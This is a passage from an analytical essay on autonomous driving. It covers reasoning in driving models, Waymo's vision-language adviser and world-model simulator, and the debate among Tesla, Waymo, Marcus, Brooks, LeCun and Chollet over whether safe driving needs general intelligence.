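Reasoning may matter more in closed-loop tests, where mistakes can build up. Seo and Joa tested Alpamayo 1.5 on 300 scenes in a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real drives. The original model completed 252 scenes without leaving the road or causing a collision. Without its reasoning, it completed 243, and its at-fault collisions rose from 13 to 21. Each scene was run once, so the difference of nine completed scenes could be due to chance, but the result is a reason not to dismiss the reasoning text because of open-loop tests.

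The researchers also found a compromise between using the reasoning and leaving it out. Alpamayo generates a path in several small steps, and at each step their method calculates one movement with the reasoning and one without it. A small additional network sets how much weight each one gets. In one scene, the reasoning text included a lane change that was not possible. The original model's path followed the text, while the adjusted model's path mostly did not. The adjusted model completed 262 scenes with seven collisions.

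Developers can also train a model to follow the action it states. DriveMA first names a simple action, such as "decelerate", and then plans a path. Zheng and colleagues rewarded the model when the path matched the action, which raised agreement from 88.5 to 98.8 percent. The rater score rose only from 8.01 to 8.05. Consistency makes a model easier to check, but it doesn't make the car safer when the stated action is wrong.

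### General models as advisers

Waymo uses a general model as one part of its driving system. Waymo says a fast part of the system combines camera, lidar and radar readings, while a slower vision-language model interprets the camera images. It trained this model with Gemini and then on its own driving data. Both send their results to a third part, which predicts traffic and generates the car's path.

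Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lanes beside it may be physically clear, so a system that looks only for free space could drive past. The vision-language model can recognise the fire and send a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route.

Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space to drive alone. Research supports both points. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, a model that wrote out its reasoning before planning took about 1.7 seconds per plan and produced no better plans than a similar model that skipped this step and took 0.2 seconds. At 25 miles an hour, a car travels 19 metres in 1.7 seconds.

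The same researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro questions about traffic scenes. It answered 69 percent of multiple-choice questions about geometry correctly, but when it had to give an object's position, only 2.4 percent of its answers were close enough. Without extra training, none of the models they tested could predict an object's path over five seconds to within a metre on average. Training on driving scenes raised one smaller model's success rate on positions from 0.1 to 46 percent, so the weakness is at least partly due to a lack of such training.

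A slow adviser can still help with a hazard that is visible from far away. Suppose a car travelling at 40 miles an hour is 100 metres from a flooded dip, and the adviser needs two seconds to recognise the danger. The car covers 36 metres in that time, which leaves 64 metres, and it needs about 23 to stop with firm braking. The advice would arrive too late if a child ran out 15 metres ahead.

The planner also needs a way to weight the advice, as it does with answers from remote assistants. Waymo's largest models are too large to run in a car, so the company trains smaller ones to imitate them, and some general knowledge may be lost. Waymo says the advice helps with situations such as an officer's hand signals at a collision. But it has published no comparison of its cars with and without the vision-language model, so it is unclear how much the model improves their driving. Waymo's recalls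 include failures in the kinds of scene where such advice should help.

### Language models as anomaly detectors

A narrower job for a general model is to notice something unusual and decide whether it matters. Detectors score well on the perception benchmarks by finding any strange object, even one the car could ignore. A language model might also recognise trouble in a combination of ordinary objects. In 2023 Amine Elhafsi and colleagues at Stanford University gave the example of a lorry carrying traffic lights. A recognition system can identify each light correctly, and a simple planner may then stop for the lights even though they aren't controlling traffic.

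In 2024, Rohan Sinha and colleagues, also at Stanford, proposed a way to deal with the delay. A fast detector compares the current scene with scenes the system has encountered before. If the scene looks unfamiliar, a slower language model assesses whether the car needs to respond, while the planner keeps to paths that leave several safe responses possible.

Developers already use general models to find rare scenes in recordings, where delay doesn't matter. For the nuReasoning dataset, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the difficulty of 30-second clips from 1 to 10. A strange object qualified only if it changed how the car drove. Human experts confirmed 82 percent of the clips that scored at least 5.

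That figure is not comparable with the far lower rate of one correct alarm in 1,000 in the earlier example of a detector on ordinary roads. Engineers had already filtered these recordings, so unusual events were probably much more common in them than in everyday driving. Huang and colleagues do not report how many rare events Gemini missed. A false alarm here only wastes a reviewer's time.

### Generating scenes for practice

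General models can also help a car that doesn't use them while driving. In February 2026 Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, which generates simulated driving scenes. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos that can generate interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained it further to produce matching camera images and lidar readings.

Engineers can change a scene with a written request, alter the road layout or the behaviour of other traffic, and send the car down a different route from the one recorded. They can also convert a dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have registered. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant and a car-sized tumbleweed.

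This weakens one objection to simulation, that it contains only the hazards somebody has built into it. An engineer no longer has to model an elephant by hand, but a person or another AI model still has to think to ask for one. Training also needs a way to judge what the car should do when it meets the elephant.

One of the demonstrations showed a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. About two months later, the San Antonio flood swept away an empty Waymo car, which led to the May recall. Waymo had thus considered flooded streets and could simulate at least one before the incident. Vanhoucke's talk had also listed flooding among the difficult rare cases in 2025, so a failure to imagine floods is not a plausible explanation for the incident.

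The coincidence does not show that simulated practice fails. Waymo has not said whether it trained or tested its driving software on flooded scenes before April, or whether the software in that car had benefited from the new simulator. The scenes also differ, because a cul-de-sac full of floating furniture is obviously impassable, while the car in San Antonio encountered water of uncertain depth.

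A generated flood can also look realistic and still train the software to respond wrongly. Ordinary videos contain much more information about how water looks than about how deep it is or when it will lift a car. The lidar readings are another problem because lidar is unreliable over smooth water. If Waymo's recordings contain few floods, the world model has had little chance to learn what the sensor would register. Waymo could test whether generated floods help by training one version of its software with them and another without, then comparing the two on recordings of real floods that neither had used in training, but it has not published such a test.

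## Does safe driving need general intelligence? The competing interpretations

People who know this record well disagree about what it means. Some developers expect one large network to learn to handle rare situations if it trains on enough driving. Waymo thinks safe driving also requires several sensors, maps, independent checks and human help. Several prominent AI researchers believe driving everywhere requires common sense that current systems lack. François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, argues that how well a system drives is weak evidence of how intelligent it is.

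### One large network and more driving

Tesla makes the most ambitious case for end-to-end models. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI team, presented it in a June 2026 conference talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*. He granted that separate modules are easier to debug, but argued that they have a low performance ceiling because information gets lost between them and nobody can write down every judgement that driving requires. He gave the example of a giant puddle on a road with a long, clear view ahead. A rule would normally keep the car out of the oncoming lane, but with nothing coming, that lane is the better choice. In another example, the car waited for a straggling chicken to finish crossing the road, and Elluswamy said it would be basically impossible to write code for what a bird wants to do.

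His main evidence that this skill carries over is China, where he said Tesla first shipped its software with "literally zero China data". He called the result "pure generalization". "Zero China data" probably means no data from Tesla's own cars there, because Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that the company was training on internet videos of Chinese streets and on simulated bus lanes.

Elluswamy roughly estimated that the network has to reduce about two billion pieces of input to two outputs, the next steering and acceleration commands. With that much input, it could learn to brake because tree branches are moving, an example of shortcut learning. To address this, Tesla searches its huge fleet for rare situations and trains the network on them. Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest problem, since a car can drive safely for a year and then have one failure that stops the whole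 programme.

He also said that the network can output detected objects or written reasoning, so engineers can trace a bad decision to its source. This is useful for debugging but a weak guarantee of safety, because the models that Wagner and colleagues tested often produced written reasoning that did not match their planned driving.

Tesla's forecasts have a poor record. In July 2025 Musk expected the robotaxi network to cover about half the US population by the end of the year, but it fell far short, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). In January 2026 he wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because "Reality has a super long tail of complexity." By then, Tesla's customers had driven nearly 7.3 billion miles with the software. By June, Elluswamy was citing 10 billion miles, but owners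 still had to supervise their cars. In the scaling studies, errors fell gradually and ever more slowly, which gives no reason to expect a threshold at any particular mileage.

Elluswamy said that driving with the software is twice as safe as driving a Tesla manually with its active safety features on. A person supervises nearly all of the miles driven with the software, so the figure measures the safety of the driver and the software together.

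Wayve, a British company, makes a similar argument without insisting on cameras alone. Wayve (2026) says that within one year its model drove in more than 500 European, North American and Japanese cities "zero-shot", meaning without training on them first. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, describes a system that adapts to new vehicles and cities in weeks, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. If adapting to a city still takes weeks, zero-shot driving is presumably not yet good enough for a commercial service. Wayve's robotaxi trials with Uber, planned for London in 2026 and then Tokyo, are a harder test. Counterpoint Research's *British Wayve of Robotaxis* calls the next year or two crucial for finding out how well the model works in practice.

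### A specialist with safeguards

Waymo answered these companies in August 2026. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, said that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. He said that even the best AI models make things up, and that a car cannot start over after an error. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving lorries, as the companies going further with end-to-end models.

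Waymo also relies on its separate path checker, which enforces physical limits and traffic law. The company rejects the idea, which it calls a "false summit", that a supervised system can gradually improve until nobody needs to supervise it. In Waymo's experience, driving with nobody in the car reveals situations that human supervisors would have handled without noticing.

The two camps' approaches are more similar than they sound. Waymo has replaced many small specialised models with a few large ones, and Tesla's network produces intermediate outputs that engineers can inspect. The camps still disagree about lidar and radar, detailed maps, the independent checker, and whether to launch area by area.

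Waymo has a much stronger safety record, which shows that its combination works on the streets it serves, but not that every part is necessary. Thirumalai said Waymo's own training experiments found that visibility was far better with all three sensors than when it removed one or more. This evidence is relevant, but Waymo has an interest in the answer. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour its long head start, and that rapid progress in AI could still produce a faster route.

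The safeguards also have limits. The checker evidently did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes. A rule against entering closed lanes helps little if the software fails to recognise that a lane is closed, so a checker is most useful when its errors differ from those of the system it checks.

Waymo's specialised driving system also takes "hints" from a vision-language model. The company is betting that a car needs some general knowledge, but that a specialised system should do the driving.

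### Common sense and models of the world

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of deep learning, argued in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* (2023) that complicated domains keep producing unanticipated cases, which often confound machine learning. He thinks current methods will not be enough to cope with these cases, and called for new ones. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised NHTSA, argued the same year that a neural network's statistical estimates are no substitute for judgement under uncertainty.

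The recalls since then fit their diagnosis quite well. But Marcus also wrote that no self-driving car had yet proved itself, which is no longer true on ordinary city streets.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, predicted in 2018 that no driverless taxi service would let riders freely choose pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city before 2032. He has scored his forecasts every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) acknowledges that Waymo offered something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco eight years early. He does not count his prediction as wrong, because people still help the cars remotely.

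He is equally strict with the 20 forecasts by car and technology executives that he tracks. Eighteen had come due by the start of 2026, and he counts none of them as fulfilled.

Brooks also predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he relaxed the definition to allow remote helpers and declared the forecast correct before the deadline. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and could not see how it would then grow to 50 in a year. Waymo now serves 15 markets, so it would have to more than triple that number, which still looks unlikely.

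Brooks's most telling evidence is an incident he saw outside his house in November 2025. A delivery lorry stood facing uphill on a steep, narrow street, with a nine-foot load sticking out from its rear lift. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried three times to squeeze past, and each time Brooks made it retreat by walking towards it. He thinks any human driver would have realised that the lorry would leave uphill, and would have turned round. The car eventually turned round, probably after a remote assistant directed it to. This is one witness's account, and he could not know what the car had detected. But the incident is closer to a failure of common sense than most of the recalls, because the right action depended on predicting what the delivery driver would do next.

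Brooks argues that people still supply part of what the cars lack, and that how often they intervene will determine whether the business is profitable. He does not argue that driving needs general intelligence.

### The teenager comparison

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, makes the best-known argument that current driving systems lack something important. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while the best driving systems need millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of simulated trials, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). LeCun repeated the comparison in February 2026 (Gairola, *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*, 2026) and that April in his lecture *World Models* (2026). He thinks these systems lack a world model, an internal model of how the physical world behaves that lets a system predict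 the results of its actions. His new company, AMI, is building such models, so he too has a commercial interest.

The comparison counts only the teenager's 20 hours behind the wheel. By 17, a person has been awake for about 100,000 hours (17 years × 365 days × 16 hours), watching objects fall, roll and collide, and has usually spent many of those hours in cars. Waymo's largest scaling study used 447,000 hours of driving, which is about 22,000 times the teenager's driving time but only four or five times their hours awake.

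LeCun would probably accept this, since he wants machines to learn about the world by observation before they learn any particular task. The fairer comparison is therefore with a pretrained model that then learns to drive. Rowe and colleagues trained such a model on at most 83 hours of Japanese driving, and it learned to plan good paths for rare American scenes. Planning these paths is far from completing a trip alone, but the result suggests that broad pretraining has closed part of the gap.

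A teenager with 20 hours of practice is not a safe driver. Many US states require 40 to 50 hours of supervised practice, but drivers aged 16 to 19 still have nearly three times the fatal crash rate per mile of older drivers. Comparing teenagers with self-driving cars gives good evidence that people learn new skills from little practice, but only weak evidence about how safe a car can become with a lot of practice.

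LeCun's argument has changed emphasis. In 2022, Meta AI's account of it included the claim that driving systems were still less reliable than people. This is no longer true of Waymo on the streets it serves. In July 2026 he pointed instead to the absence of Level 5 cars, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. He also credits specialised systems with safety benefits. In an American Academy of Arts & Sciences publication, he attributes a 40 percent reduction in frontal collisions to automatic emergency braking, which uses a type of neural network he helped develop.

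### Skill and the efficiency of learning

Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence, which the other arguments tend to mix. He defines skill as how well a system does a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks are. According to ARC Prize, the organisation behind his puzzle-based tests, the difference matters because developers with unlimited data or built-in knowledge can give a system as much skill as they like.

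Suppose two cars learn to drive equally well in snow, one after 10,000 hours of snowy driving and the other after 20. The second learned from one five-hundredth of the data. But if it had already driven a million hours on ice and mud, much of that advantage came from the earlier training its developers gave it.

On this view, a car could be very safe without being intelligent. Chollet has said that enough data could in principle solve driving without any real intelligence, though he thought it more efficient to combine learned perception with explicit models of the car's surroundings. He suggested a different test for a car that could drive anywhere, which is to have the same system learn to fly an airliner and measure how much data and human engineering that takes.

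He also predicted, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024, that a self-driving car from the San Francisco Bay Area would fail in New York or London, and said that such cars need training on "each specific environment". Wayve's 500 cities and Tesla's launch in China suggest that this was too strong, although neither company's claim is precise enough to refute it. Controlled evidence supports a weaker version of his prediction, since a planner trained only in Boston made path errors about twice as large in Singapore but did not break down completely.

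In the same interview, Chollet took the failure of language models on his ARC puzzles as evidence that they could not adapt to anything new. Six months later, OpenAI's o3 model scored at least 76 percent on them. He still argues in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization", and he favours systems that adapt while they work on a problem. The Boston planner adapted a little in this way in Singapore, recovering some of its lost accuracy by adjusting itself during the test.

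### What a rare failure proves

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that a car's failure at something odd does not imply that it lacks general intelligence. Many commentators assume that it does. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, which is a matter of degree along a huge number of dimensions. A system can be outstanding on most of them and still make mistakes that no human would make. Similarly, people fall for optical illusions without lacking general intelligence.

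Self-driving software counts as narrow because it can't do tasks outside driving, such as choosing a legal chess move. That would be true even if it handled flooded roads safely. Its failures on such roads might show whether its competence carries over to new situations within driving.

How much one failure reveals depends on how likely it would have been in each case:

strength of evidence = chance of failure if competence is narrow ÷ chance of failure if competence is broad

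Some failures are much stronger evidence of narrow competence than others, as two examples with invented numbers show. Suppose a narrow system would misjudge a flooded road 20 percent of the time and a broadly competent driver 10 percent of the time. The mistake is twice as likely from a narrow system, so someone who began with even odds should, after seeing it, put the chance of narrow competence at 67 percent. Now suppose that removing one cone from a roadworks site makes a narrow system fail half the time and a broadly competent driver fail once in 200 attempts. This failure is 100 times as likely from a narrow system, so someone who began with even odds should put the chance at 99 percent.

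They also apply only to a test that somebody chose in advance, whereas news reports pick out failures from a huge number of encounters. If a fleet meets 10,000 unusual scenes and fails at one in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure is 99.995 percent. If it fails at one in 100, the chance is practically 100 percent. The ratio of these two chances is about 1, so the existence of a shocking video is almost no evidence about which kind of fleet produced it.

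Most of the recalls are weak evidence that the cars lack general intelligence. In several of them, as in the San Antonio flood, the car had registered the hazard but responded badly. A driver with plenty of general knowledge can also misjudge which of two dangers is worse, and engineers can sometimes correct this error by changing how the car ranks them. People drive into floods and past school buses despite their general intelligence, so the same mistakes in a car cannot show that the car lacks it. In Austin, a human assistant also gave the car the wrong answer about a bus.

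Repeated failures after a correction are more revealing. In Chollet's terms, Waymo's June remedy gave the cars skill at some freeway closures, but that skill did not generalize to the rest.

The simulation results are the strongest support for the inference. TransFuser++ failed completely at a construction site when researchers removed the warning sign, even though the lane was still blocked. PlanT 2.0 planned to drive off towards oncoming cars because its own car was at a slight angle. People rarely make these mistakes, and the researchers chose the changes before they saw the results.

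Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a reply even here, citing research which found that classifiers fooled by certain images were responding consistently to real patterns that people cannot see. Similarly, cones and signs in the driving simulator did predict a blocked lane. The driving models had learned something true about their training environment, but not what mattered on the altered road. Their failures are therefore good evidence that these models had narrow competence, but weak evidence about larger systems with more varied training.

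Successes call for the same caution. Tesla's car waited for the last chicken to cross, but its training data may have contained many birds crossing roads. The car's behaviour would be evidence of broad understanding only if Tesla showed that the model had not trained on anything similar.

### Help from people and from service limits

A robotaxi service can draw on general intelligence even if its cars lack it, because it employs people. Brooks counts three groups at Waymo: customer agents who talk to passengers, remote assistants who advise the cars, and gig workers who go out to do things the cars cannot, such as closing a door left open.

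The amount of help may be small. Brooks writes that cars are believed to need remote advice every few miles. If that means every five miles, a fleet driving 50 million miles a quarter would make 10 million requests, or about 76 a minute. If each request took 30 seconds, an average of 38 people would be busy at any one time, fewer than one for every 100 Waymo cars.

Even a small amount of remote help can be decisive, since the car presumably requests it in the scenes it handles worst. But assistants can help only when the car detects that it is uncertain and has time to wait. No assistant could have braked in time for the woman who was thrown into the Cruise car's lane less than a second before it hit her. Waymo's low crash rate depends on its cars handling many ordinary emergencies without help.

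Staff also supply general competence when they set service limits. For example, they use their knowledge of rain, drainage and risk when they read a weather forecast and keep the cars off roads that may flood. These limits don't protect against a hazard that nobody foresees, such as a burst water main.

People therefore seem to supply much of the general competence in today's robotaxi services, though they don't do the second-by-second driving. Whether this counts as full autonomy depends partly on definitions. Brooks thinks Level 4 means a car that needs no such help, while SAE International's taxonomy explicitly permits remote assistance. The definition affects what companies can fairly advertise, but not how safe the cars are.

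### What would change each side's mind

Each of these disagreements is open to evidence, although companies would have to publish more than they do now.

- **Cameras and one network, or Waymo's safeguards?** Tesla would have a strong case if its cars drove 50 million miles without supervision, in rain and glare as well as sunshine, with an injury-crash rate close to Waymo's. That would mean about 34 such crashes, compared with 189 for human drivers by Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's case would be stronger if Tesla's crashes clustered in conditions where lidar or radar would have helped, or if Waymo published simulations of its own system without the checker.
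- **Do driving skills carry over to a new city?** Wayve or Tesla could count how often a safety driver takes over during the first 10,000 miles in a city that contributed no training data. A rate close to that in familiar cities would refute Chollet's 2024 prediction. A rate ten times higher would largely support it.
- **Do cars need common sense that they lack?** Brooks has already named the measure, which is how often people intervene. If requests per mile keep falling as services expand into snow and onto freeways, the sceptics should give ground. If each expansion brings new kinds of request as fast as engineers deal with the old ones, the developers should. A company could also replay the requests in simulation with nobody answering, and count how many end in a good decision, a blocked road or a crash.
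- **Does a car need a world model of the kind LeCun proposes?** A system that had never trained on driving, and passed a driving test after 20 hours of practice, would answer his challenge directly. If it relied on a world model, he would be right about the remedy as well. If today's methods instead spread to nearly all roads through sheer quantity of data, he could still be right about how slowly machines learn but wrong that this holds back driving.
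- **Is the skill bought case by case?** A developer could train a system on lanes closed by cones, then test it on lanes closed by barrels, parked patrol cars and hand-painted signs. If it needs fewer examples for each new kind of closure, it is getting better at learning, which is what Chollet means by intelligence. If it needs as many for the tenth kind as for the first, its developers are still buying skill one case at a time.
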